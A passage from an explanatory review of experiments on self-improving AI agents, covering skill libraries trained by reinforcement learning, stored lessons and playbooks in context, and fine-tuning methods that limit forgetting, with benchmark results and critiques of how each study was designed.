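The formula above has five tokens. If the model wrote a minus sign instead of the plus, it would earn 80% of the maximum reward, because one edit would correct the formula. But the equally correct `in1 + in0` would earn only 60%, because two tokens differ from the reference. RLAD needs no reference abstraction, since it scores a hint only by its effect on the solver.

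Models trained this way lost much less accuracy when the numbers changed and were less affected by distracting facts. Imitation alone often produced formulas that didn't fit the problem, and RL made the formulas more faithful. The models also improved on some tasks outside school mathematics. Like RLAD, though, AbstRaL works out a new abstraction for every problem and stores nothing.

### Giving credit to a skill

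Once an agent stores its abstractions, it is harder to decide how much to reward each one. RLAD can test a hint immediately on the problem it was written for. A stored skill may not help until many tasks later, when the agent may retrieve several skills at once and may also have become a better solver. If the agent then succeeds, the success might be due partly to the skill, partly to the choice of that skill and partly to the agent's own ability. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution (2026)*, a survey, concludes that rewards for whole tasks can fail to separate the quality of skills from the capability of the agent using them.

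*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen et al., 2026) avoids the problem by training only the model that uses the skills. OpenAI's o3 writes the skills from both successful and failed attempts. The library starts with 55 skills, and o3 adds more during training for the types of task the agent keeps failing. The agent learns through GRPO, a common RL method that samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

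On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating a plate and putting it in a cabinet, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 89.9% of the time with SkillRL and 77.6% with GRPO alone. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the skills. But their agent was also trained on 7,500 demonstrations written with o3, and the GRPO baseline had none. Without the demonstrations, SkillRL reached 65.2%, less than GRPO alone. None of the reported variants combines the demonstrations with an empty skill library, so the skills' own contribution is unknown.

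Another comparison suggests that the model writing the skills needs to be capable. When the 7-billion-parameter model replaced o3 as the teacher, the success rate fell to 42.5%. Kimi-K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, improved from 71.2% to 88.5% without o3's help and to 91.4% with it.

### Rewarding skills for the next task

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, reward a skill when it helps with a later task. Their method, SAGE, trains an agent on pairs of similar tasks. The agent solves the first task by writing small Python functions, saves those that run without error and can call them in the second. If r₁ and r₂ are the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, the new rewards are

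R₁ = r₁ + 1 if both tasks succeed and the second uses a function from the first

R₂ = r₂ + 1 if the second task succeeds and uses such a function

One pair comes from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents operate through code. The first task is to message the user's parents and siblings who have no account with Venmo, a payment app, and the second is to do the same for siblings and roommates. The trained agent took 14 steps on the first task and wrote functions for logging in, finding contacts, checking Venmo accounts and sending messages. It completed the second in five steps by calling those functions. Each task earned a reward of 2 instead of 1. If the agent had hard-coded the parents' names, its functions would probably have been useless for the second task and earned no bonus.

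AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three similar tasks. The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter model, including a test in which Wang and colleagues emptied the trained agent's library before each task.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all three completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 |
| SAGE, library emptied | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |
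| SAGE, library kept | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |

The bottom two rows use the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the stored functions. Keeping the library hardly changed the number of tasks completed, but it cut the number of steps by about a quarter and raised the share of fully completed scenarios by 5.9 points. The successes were therefore more concentrated, which makes sense if the tasks in a scenario share functions, because the quality of one function then affects every task that uses it.

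SAGE leads GRPO by 8.9 points on scenarios overall, and by 3.0 points when the library is empty. Its agent had first imitated 1,129 examples by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Wang and colleagues tested whether this preparation could explain the lead. Giving GRPO the same preparation didn't help, and it completed 51.2% of scenarios. They also varied the bonus. The agent completed 55.4% of scenarios when trained on pairs of tasks with no bonus, and 56.6% with a bonus whenever both tasks succeeded, whether or not the second used a stored function. Tying the bonus to use of a stored function therefore seems to matter. However, the averages come from three evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much results might vary between training runs.

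Chains of three tasks lowered the score to 54.8%, even though longer chains should better measure a skill's value. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the useful functions come from the first task, so later tasks mainly reward using them. By the later tasks, different attempts also have different libraries, which makes their scores harder to compare.

### Estimating a skill's value from its record

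Instead of waiting for a later task, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, estimate a skill's value from past results. A single model searches the library, ranks the five skills it finds, attempts the task with the top one and writes a new skill afterwards. Each stored skill has a running score U, which the system updates after every attempt for which the search found that skill:

U ← 0.95 U + 0.05 r

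where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A skill with a score of 0.80 rises to 0.81 after a success and falls to 0.76 after a failure. All five skills receive the same update, although the model used only one of them, so a useless skill can build up a good score by appearing alongside a useful one.

The model earns a reward for ranking skills in the order of their scores. For writing a new skill, it earns

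r − the highest U among the five

A success earns 0.1 if the best available skill scores 0.9, but 0.7 if the best scores only 0.3, because in that case the library evidently lacked a good method for the task. A failure always earns zero or less.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substitute for the skill's effect on future tasks, which is not yet known. Another weakness is that the outcome is settled before the model writes the skill, so a precise summary and a useless one would earn the same reward after the same attempt. The reward favours whatever the model tends to write after unexpected successes, and the quality of the text affects the reward only indirectly, through later tasks.

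Even so, the full system succeeded on 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.9% for the same model trained without a library. Training with a library but neither of the special rewards gave 90.2%, so a little over half of the total gain came without those rewards. Removing only the reward for writing skills lowered the full system's success rate by 2.6 points.

One of the library's most heavily used skills came from a task in which the agent tried to heat a plate on a stove, found that this didn't work and switched to the microwave. The agent used the skill 593 times. With this skill, it went straight to the microwave on a new task and finished in six actions, the minimum possible.

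### Testing skills that are already stored

A direct way to measure how much a skill helps would be to run the agent many times with it and many times without it. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an improvement in success rate from 50% to 60% takes roughly 390 attempts with the skill and 390 without it. For a library of 5,000 skills, the limit in Skill1, that comes to nearly four million attempts, and the results would go out of date as the agent's weights changed.

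Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, look for faulty skills more efficiently by attaching testable conditions to each skill. These state when the skill applies and what observable behavior to expect from an agent following it. The conditions may be too loose if an attempt meets them but fails, or too strict if an attempt breaks them but succeeds. A language model then proposes a revision, which the system accepts only if the new conditions predict past outcomes at least as well as the old ones.

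Skill-V succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks, slightly fewer than Skill1, and on 85.9% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 82.9% for Skill1. Its library was much smaller than Skill1's. Ma and colleagues caution that a mismatch doesn't prove that a particular skill caused the success or failure. They use it only to decide which skills to re-examine.

### What training experiments can establish

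These experiments can show that models learn to write more useful abstractions, and that a given abstraction helps a given solver. Testing the second claim requires changing only the abstraction while keeping the weights fixed, such as by running RLAD's solver with and without hints, or SAGE with and without its stored functions. In both cases, the gains are smaller than the headline figures.

It is less clear whether the ability to write abstractions carries over to unfamiliar tasks. On a harder AppWorld test that includes two apps absent from training, SAGE completed 50.1% of tasks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO. Wang and colleagues report the empty-library test only for the ordinary tasks, so their results don't show how much of that lead comes from the stored functions.

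These experiments also show little about learning over long periods. In SAGE's main tests, the library lasts for only three similar tasks, so entries have hardly any time to become outdated or contradict one another. Skill1 accumulates thousands of skills, but its weights also change during training. To find out what a growing library can do by itself, researchers have to keep the weights fixed while the library grows.

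## Experiments in which agents keep notes, workflows and programs

An agent can learn while its weights stay fixed, but everything it learns has to reach the model through the context. In the update rule, θ stays the same and only s changes. Researchers can use this approach with commercial models whose weights they can't access, and they can read what the agent has learned.

### The learning cycle

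The agent attempts a task and a verifier judges the attempt. A language model, often the same one that runs the agent, then reads the trajectory and extracts reusable items, which the harness stores. For each new task, the harness retrieves stored items that look relevant and adds them to the context. Some systems also revise items after later attempts and delete those that prove wrong or useless, as the database agent would have to do when its tables change.

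Systems differ mainly in what they store and in where the verdict comes from.

### Lessons in prose

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents retry tasks they have failed. After each failure, a model reads the trajectory and writes a short explanation of what went wrong and what to do instead. The next attempt starts with that explanation in the context. The agent keeps only its last few explanations, usually one to three.

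Reflexion tested written self-reflection on 134 ALFWorld household tasks. Under a crude feedback rule, the agent had to reflect and start again if it repeated an action more than three times with the same result or took more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of the tasks within 12 rounds of retries. The baseline agent used ReAct, a standard format in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. It could also retry, but without reflections, and stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, written reflections raised accuracy 8 percentage points above what the agent achieved when shown only its previous attempt.

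Reflexion's lessons apply only to the task that produced them. The same is true in a finance experiment from *FINCOSMOS* (2026), where an agent built on Claude edits its own memory between attempts. The agent failed all ten tasks at first and eventually passed them all, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task. That median alone is weak evidence of learning, since an agent with no memory and a 2% chance of passing each session would need a median of about 34. The agent also failed fewer of the 15 individual checks as it practised, which is better evidence. It received a detailed report after every session, which few real jobs provide.

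Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, carried lessons from one task to another. Their agent first works through a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry its failures. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for good practices shared by successes on different tasks. It keeps a numbered list of insights, which it can change in four ways:

- add a new insight, with an importance score of 2
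- edit an insight, which raises its score by 1
- upvote an insight, which also raises its score by 1
- downvote an insight, which lowers its score by 1

The system deletes an insight when its score reaches zero. The agent gets one attempt at each test task, with the full list of insights and a few similar past successes in its context.

Compared with ReAct, success rose from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA. In both cases, feedback on success or failure during training came from the environment. One insight was to think about an item's typical use when searching for it, after which the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners instead of in drawers and cabinets. However, the agent ran on GPT-3.5, while the stronger GPT-4 wrote the insights. When GPT-3.5 wrote them too, HotpotQA accuracy was 32%, so 7 of the 11 points gained there depended on using GPT-4 to write the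 insights.

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the model that runs the agent also judges whether each attempt succeeded, so no outside verdict is needed. It then writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. These items record strategies from successful attempts and warnings from failed ones. For a new task, the harness finds the most similar past task and adds its items to the agent's instructions. In one example, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it checked only the table of recent orders and gave the latest date. With memory, it opened the full order history and found the right one.

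The main test was WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, success on 684 tasks rose from 40.5% without memory to 48.8% with it, and the average number of steps fell from 9.7 to 8.3. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the same model fixed 34.2% without memory and 38.8% with it. On the WebArena shopping tasks, success was 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

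The self-judgements were right only 72.7% of the time on those shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found that the agent's success rate hardly changed when the judge's accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. Perhaps sensible general advice, such as checking the full order history, is useful even when the agent draws it from an attempt it has misjudged.

### Editing a playbook item by item

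When an agent keeps all its lessons in one document and a model rewrites that document after each task, the model can cut most of the notes in a single update. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this "context collapse" in *Agentic Context Engineering*. In one run on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, an agent had built up 18,282 tokens of notes after 60 updates and was scoring 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

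Their own system, ACE, divides the document into separate items. Each has an identifier, a short piece of advice and two counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. One model plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts the task and marks which items helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt and extracts lessons, if necessary over several rounds.
3. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new items.

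Ordinary code, not a language model, then adds the new items and updates the counters, leaving all other text unchanged. Periodically, the system compares items by meaning and merges near-duplicates. If the database agent used ACE, after its first mistake with the old price column the code would add one to a counter on the price item, add a new item about `prc_v2`, and leave the notes on musical instruments unchanged.

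Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. The average score over four measures of success rose from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector could see correct solutions during training, and to 57.2% when it had only the results of running the agent's code. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that perform best in tests, reached 46.4%.

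Another experiment replaced ACE's item-by-item updates with full rewrites of the playbook. On AppWorld's ordinary tasks, the agent completed 63.7% without a playbook, 67.3% with the rewritten one and 76.2% with the itemised one, so most of the gain came from updating the playbook item by item. The playbook more than doubled the text the model had to read at test time. In a test with GPT-5.1, however, OpenAI's servers could reuse about 92% of that text from a cache, which made it much cheaper to process.

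### Past solutions as examples

An agent can also store its successful trajectories without the extraction step and read the most similar ones before a new task. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) attributes this approach's gains mainly to accumulating successful examples, and argues that the quantity and quality of an agent's examples can matter as much as a complex design.

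ExpeL stores both insights and past successes, and which helped more depended on the benchmark. On ALFWorld's household tasks, it scored 55% with past successes alone and 50% with insights alone. On HotpotQA's research questions, it scored 31% with past successes and 36% with insights. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that household tasks depend on specific sequences of actions, which an agent can copy, while research questions call for general guidance on analysing what it finds.

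The examples have to match the task. When the ALFWorld agent received randomly chosen past successes instead of similar ones, its success rate fell from 59% to 42.5%, only slightly above the rate with no memory.

### Workflows and programs

A workflow lies between a full trajectory and a general lesson. It keeps the sequence of steps but leaves out the details of the original task. For example, several shopping tasks might yield the workflow "search for the product, open its page, read the price." In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) extracted workflows either from training examples or from the test tasks as the agent worked through them. They reported relative improvements in success of 51.1% on WebArena and 24.6% on Mind2Web, a collection of tasks from many real websites.

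Ouyang and colleagues later compared three kinds of memory on WebArena, with the same retrieval and storage for each, so only the stored content differed. One kind, past solutions, came from the Synapse method. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | No memory | Past solutions | Workflows | Lessons (ReasoningBank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
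| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with no memory, workflows gave the Gemini models relative gains of 9% and 2% and made Claude 2% worse, far from the 51.1% gain in the earlier test. The later test doesn't refute the earlier one, because it used different models and agent software, and Ouyang and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing best. But a large relative gain over a weak agent is evidently a poor guide to how much the same kind of memory will help a stronger one.

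A workflow stored as a program can do more, because the agent can run it. Voyager pioneered this in 2023 with GPT-4 playing Minecraft. It wrote a program for each goal, such as crafting a tool, and revised the program when it failed. Once the model judged the goal reached, Voyager stored the program with a description, and later programs could call it. Two systems from 2025 applied the idea to websites. Agent Skill Induction turns successful sequences of clicks and keystrokes into functions and test-runs them before keeping them. SkillWeaver has an agent explore a website, practise tasks there and package what works as functions that other agents can use.

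Unlike written advice, a program can be run to check for errors before it enters the library. A program also replaces many steps with one call, which is why SAGE's agent needed fewer steps when it kept its stored functions. Programs are less flexible, though. If a website moves a button, a function that clicks on the old position fails, while an agent following written advice can look for the button.

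### Skills that cross environments

All the agents described so far learned and worked in one kind of environment at a time. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) built one memory across ten kinds, including household simulations, online shops, tool use and data analysis. They used 12,489 training tasks and 1,230 test tasks. Household actions such as "open drawer" are useless in an online shop, but the procedure of searching, checking and then acting may be the same in both.

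LifeMem therefore groups trajectories by workflow instead of by topic. When a new trajectory arrives, the system finds the four most similar ones in memory, and a language model decides whether the newcomer belongs in one of their clusters or needs its own. A large cluster can become too mixed, so the system represents each of its n trajectories as a vector **x** of length 1 and calculates

R = |(1/n) Σ **x**ᵢ|

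R is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and about 0.71 if half point in one direction and half at right angles to it. LifeMem splits a cluster when it has more than 50 trajectories and R is below 0.95. A model then writes one skill for each cluster, in general terms. For a new task, the agent receives similar trajectories from the same environment, plus the skills from their clusters, which may draw on other environments.

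Qiu and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the agent on each type of task twice, just after it had learned that type and at the end. Backward transfer is the average relative change between the two scores. For example, if a score falls from 50% to 45%, the change is −10%. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Memory | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 28.8% | – |
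| Past solutions (Synapse) | 39.2% | −7.0% |
| Lessons and past solutions (ExpeL) | 41.9% | +3.1% |
| Skills from an unsorted memory (AutoSkill) | 33.2% | −8.5% |
| LifeMem | 44.1% | +5.7% |

The agent with Synapse forgot even though its weights and old trajectories were intact. According to Qiu and colleagues, it retrieved more irrelevant trajectories as the memory filled up. LifeMem also had the best average score and the best backward transfer with two other models.

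However, an agent's backward transfer can be positive even when memory lowers its score. On web browsing, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.1% without any memory and 34.1% with LifeMem, yet its backward transfer was +3.3%. Backward transfer compares the agent with its own earlier score, which the memory had already lowered.

Most of LifeMem's advantage over no memory comes from the stored trajectories. With GPT-4o-mini, trajectories alone gave 42.8%, skills alone 37.6% and both together 44.1%. The skills seem more useful on unfamiliar tasks. On FEVER, a fact-checking task absent from training, skills without trajectories raised the score from 40% to 47%. The order of training also mattered. Qiu and colleagues normally presented similar tasks together, and shuffling them lowered the final score from 44.1% to 39.6%. An agent in deployment can't choose the order of its tasks, but holding tasks back and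 storing them in small batches of the same type recovered almost half of the loss.

LifeMem's training trajectories came from existing datasets and from GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o-mini, rather than from the agent itself. The experiment therefore tests how to organise experience, but not whether an agent could collect equally good experience on its own.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

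*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compares two kinds of feedback that are common in ordinary work: a customer accepting a solution and a colleague correcting a mistake. It uses the banking tasks of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which another language model plays the customer. The agent has to search about 700 policy documents for the bank's rules, and it succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

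The baseline agent can search the documents but remembers nothing between conversations. The learning agents also have Spark, a memory service made by the researchers' own company. After each conversation, a learning agent writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, it learns only whether it succeeded. After a failure, it is allowed to record what to avoid but not to guess the right action. In the other condition, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Every agent attempts the same 97 tasks four times.

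| Agent | Average success over four attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

Verdicts raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success to 1.6 times the baseline. These averages include the first attempt, when the agent had no lesson from that task. On the fourth attempt, Mistral Large with corrections solved 23 tasks and Claude solved 48. But Mistral Large was less consistent with corrections, repeating a success on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% with verdicts alone.

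The agent may have been looking up answers, since the correction for a task contains its solution and the agent then gets the same task again. Tablan and colleagues argue that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also gave each model the other's notes. Mistral Large rose to 28.9% with Claude's notes, more than with its own. This shows that a different model could use the notes, but the tasks were still the same.

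The first attempts are a better test of whether lessons carry over to new tasks. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the later tasks its memory held lessons from most of the others. Yet Mistral Large with corrections solved only 9 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 6 for the baseline, and Claude solved 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues found these differences too small to distinguish from chance, and suggest that each banking task depends on its own rule. Although each condition ran only once, the experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to handle recurring cases, but not that they became better at banking in general.

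### How stored text goes wrong

**Wrong lessons.** A model can misdiagnose a failure and save the misdiagnosis. In ExpeL, including Reflexion's explanations in the material for extracting insights lowered HotpotQA accuracy from 39% to 29%, almost the level of an agent with no memory. ExpeL suggests that some of the explanations may have been invented. ACE has the same weakness when feedback is poor. On FiNER, a task of labelling figures in financial reports, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the agent learned during the test without seeing correct answers.

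Harmful advice reduces ACE's accuracy less when it is occasional. Zhang and colleagues instructed the Reflector to write harmful advice at regular intervals while ACE trained on FiNER with correct answers. Accuracy was 66.7% with harmful advice at every step and 76.1% with harmful advice at every fifth step, not far below the 78.3% achieved without interference.

**Stale lessons.** The websites, apps and bank policies in these experiments stay the same throughout, so the results provide almost no evidence about lessons that become false. Scoring lessons by past usefulness may even keep such lessons in memory longer. For example, an ExpeL insight with eight upvotes has a score of 10. If the environment then changes, deleting the insight takes ten downvotes, unless the model rewrites it first.

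**Poor retrieval and crowding.** Retrieving more memories can make an agent worse. On WebArena's shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate was 49.7% with lessons from one past task, 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four, compared with 39.0% without memory. Adding the second-best match evidently lowered the success rate. ACE instead shows the agent its whole playbook, which worked equally well on FiNER whether the playbook was limited to 10,000 or 100,000 tokens. FiNER consists of one narrow kind of task, so most items in its playbook are probably relevant, which is less likely on a varied set of websites.

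Several systems from 2026 are designed to manage the library instead of only adding to it. LifeMem's clusters are meant to improve retrieval. Spark rejects low-quality contributions, merges duplicates, removes old items and reconciles conflicting ones. Agents also rate the items they retrieve, which affects later rankings. But all the feedback in the banking experiment was correct, so the experiment didn't test how well Spark handles bad lessons.

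*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) proposes recording the trajectory behind each tip, so that an engineer who discovers that an attempt was misjudged can find every tip that came from it. The system also sorts tips into strategies, ways to recover from errors and ways to save effort, and retrieves only those that suit the task. Its two success measures rose from 69.6% to 73.2% and from 50.0% to 64.3%.

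A stricter approach is to test each lesson before adding it. Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, switched 12 candidate lessons on and off at random across 20,400 simulated customer-service decisions to estimate each lesson's effect separately. To pass, a lesson had to help overall without doing appreciable harm in any type of situation. Two passed, including one that told the agent to change the customer's address before doing anything else. Four lessons that encouraged the agent to ask or confirm again failed because each did harm in at least one type of situation.

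A useless lesson can pass even this kind of test. In a separate experiment on tool use, Mitra and Saluja accepted a lesson to run a particular command when the current folder is unknown. Its estimated benefit was 4.9 percentage points when they accepted it, but −0.3 points on 120 new scenarios. If researchers test many lessons and keep the best, some will have done well by luck, so the selected lessons need a second test on new tasks.

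### What developers' own comparisons leave open

Nearly all these results come from the system's own developers, and most compare an agent with a memory to the same agent without one. A higher score in such a comparison doesn't show that the agent learned from its experience. The model that writes the lessons may be more capable than the agent, as in ExpeL. The developers may also have tried many versions of the notes and kept the one that scored best, which can raise the score even if no version contains anything the agent discovered.

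Mitra and Saluja measured this second effect. Their agent used a 9-billion-parameter model, and a larger model wrote its notes. In one condition, the larger model read the agent's mistakes. In the other, it followed the same procedure of writing notes, testing them and keeping the better ones, but never saw what the agent had done. On 2,997 new customer-service decisions, the agent scored 70.3% without notes, 76.8% with notes written without seeing its behavior, and 80.9% with notes based on its mistakes. About 60% of the improvement therefore required no experience. In both conditions, the larger model had been told the rules the agent was supposed to follow, so it could restate them in the notes without seeing the agent's behavior.

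The remaining 4 points came from access to the agent's mistakes, but this gain didn't carry over to complete conversations, where the agent succeeded 82.9% of the time without notes and 81.6% with the notes based on its mistakes. That difference is well within chance. The notes changed the agent's behaviour as intended, reducing the number of conversations in which it changed the items in an order before the address from six to zero, but this didn't lead to more successful conversations.

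## Experiments that change the weights without erasing old skills

Training can turn a written note into learned behavior that takes up no space in the context. But it also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so an experiment on weight updates has to test old skills as well as new ones.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to a model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good responses and adjust the weights to make each token of those responses more likely. This doesn't require a verifier. The examples usually come from people or another model, and they differ from the model's own responses in ways unrelated to correctness, such as wording, length and the order of steps, so the model learns to copy those differences too.

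Suppose the developers of the database agent fine-tune it on 500 queries that an engineer wrote without explanations. The agent may learn the table layout, but it may also stop explaining its answers to unrelated questions, because the same weights produce both the queries and those answers.

### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with RL. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. In the RL runs, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

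Models tend to both learn more and forget more with more training, so comparing one RL model with one supervised model could mislead. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had reached the same accuracy on the new task. The RL models kept nearly all their old abilities as they improved, while the supervised models lost old abilities as they gained new ones. The loss was most severe in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

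Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far training moves the model's outputs, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · ln[π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible responses. The divergence is measured in nats and is 0 if training changes nothing.

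Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. RL rewards both equally, so nothing pushes the model to change. But if every demonstration uses B, supervised fine-tuning may leave the model giving A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. The divergence is then

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36 nats

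although accuracy has not improved at all. A milder shift, to 50% each, gives 0.19 nats.

To test this explanation, the researchers used a small network that could tell odd from even handwritten digits and recognise clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct response to a picture of a 4, so the network could be right in many ways. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. This is a problem for methods that prevent forgetting by penalising changes to the weights, since a large change may do less harm than a small one.

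Shenfeld and colleagues also found the set of perfectly accurate digit labels closest to the network's original behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. RL's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, not from any special protection against forgetting.

On-policy training, which uses attempts by the current model, tends to find nearby solutions because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose the model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves 80% A and 20% B. This is the always-correct solution closest to the original model, with a divergence of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.92 for always answering A and 2.30 for always answering B. (These figures swap the two models in the divergence formula, as the proof in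 *RL's Razor* does.) Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL converges to the closest always-correct solution that the model can represent.

The evidence is weaker for language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers do not know why a shift on the new task damages old abilities. The largest model they trained had 7 billion parameters.

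On-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Agents trained with PPO, a common on-policy method, lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking once training moved on to diagonal parking. A small controller that learns to park from scratch may have no nearby solution to move towards, whereas a pretrained language model often has one because it can already do the new task some of the time.

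### Learning from a demonstration without copying it

RL needs a verifier, and many tasks lack one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, obtain on-policy training from demonstrations alone by using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and a demonstration of how to answer it, while the student sees only the question. Training repeats three steps:

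1. The student writes a response.
2. The teacher reads that response and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the demonstration for a database question uses the new price column, `prc_v2`, but the student writes `prc`. The teacher gives `prc_v2` a higher probability at that point, so training corrects the column name. Training changes little where the teacher and student already agree, so the student keeps its own way of explaining the query.

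In symbols, the aim is to minimise

KL(student(· | x) ‖ teacher(· | x, c))

where x is the question and c is the demonstration. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the two models swapped. They also gave the teacher a slowly moving average of the student's weights.

The method works only if seeing a demonstration makes the model a good teacher. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% when given the relevant demonstration. With the demonstration, the teacher's outputs differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations in the ordinary way.

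The researchers then taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. A direct question might ask which regions an earthquake affected, and an indirect one might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
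| Further training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the context | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation evidently taught the model more than a list of answers. The untrained model did slightly better when it was always given the right article, but a real search tool would sometimes fail to find it.

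In the main retention test, one model learned tool use, science and medicine in turn. It improved at each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined soon after training moved on. In separate tests on single skills, only self-distillation improved the new skill without a significant loss on general benchmarks, though Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some loss remains.

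Self-distillation also preserved more of a model's reasoning than supervised fine-tuning did. Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model that reasons at length before answering, initially scored 31.2% on medical questions. Supervised fine-tuning on answers without reasoning cut its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and lowered its score to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data kept most of the reasoning and raised the score to 43.7%.

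The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from its context. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion. It was poor at making large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to reason step by step when it didn't already do so. Student models also sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because they had copied the phrase from their teacher models.

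### Changing only a few memory slots

Another approach limits which weights can change. LoRA, a popular and efficient form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, it learns W + BA, where B might have 32 columns and A 32 rows. The addition then has about 262,000 trained numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. But the addition can still alter the model's response to any input, so training fewer numbers does not by itself protect old knowledge.

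Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which each token reads only a few. They wanted to update the slots that matter for a new fact and leave alone those the model uses for everything else. For each batch of training text, they scored every slot as

share of this batch's reads × ln[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

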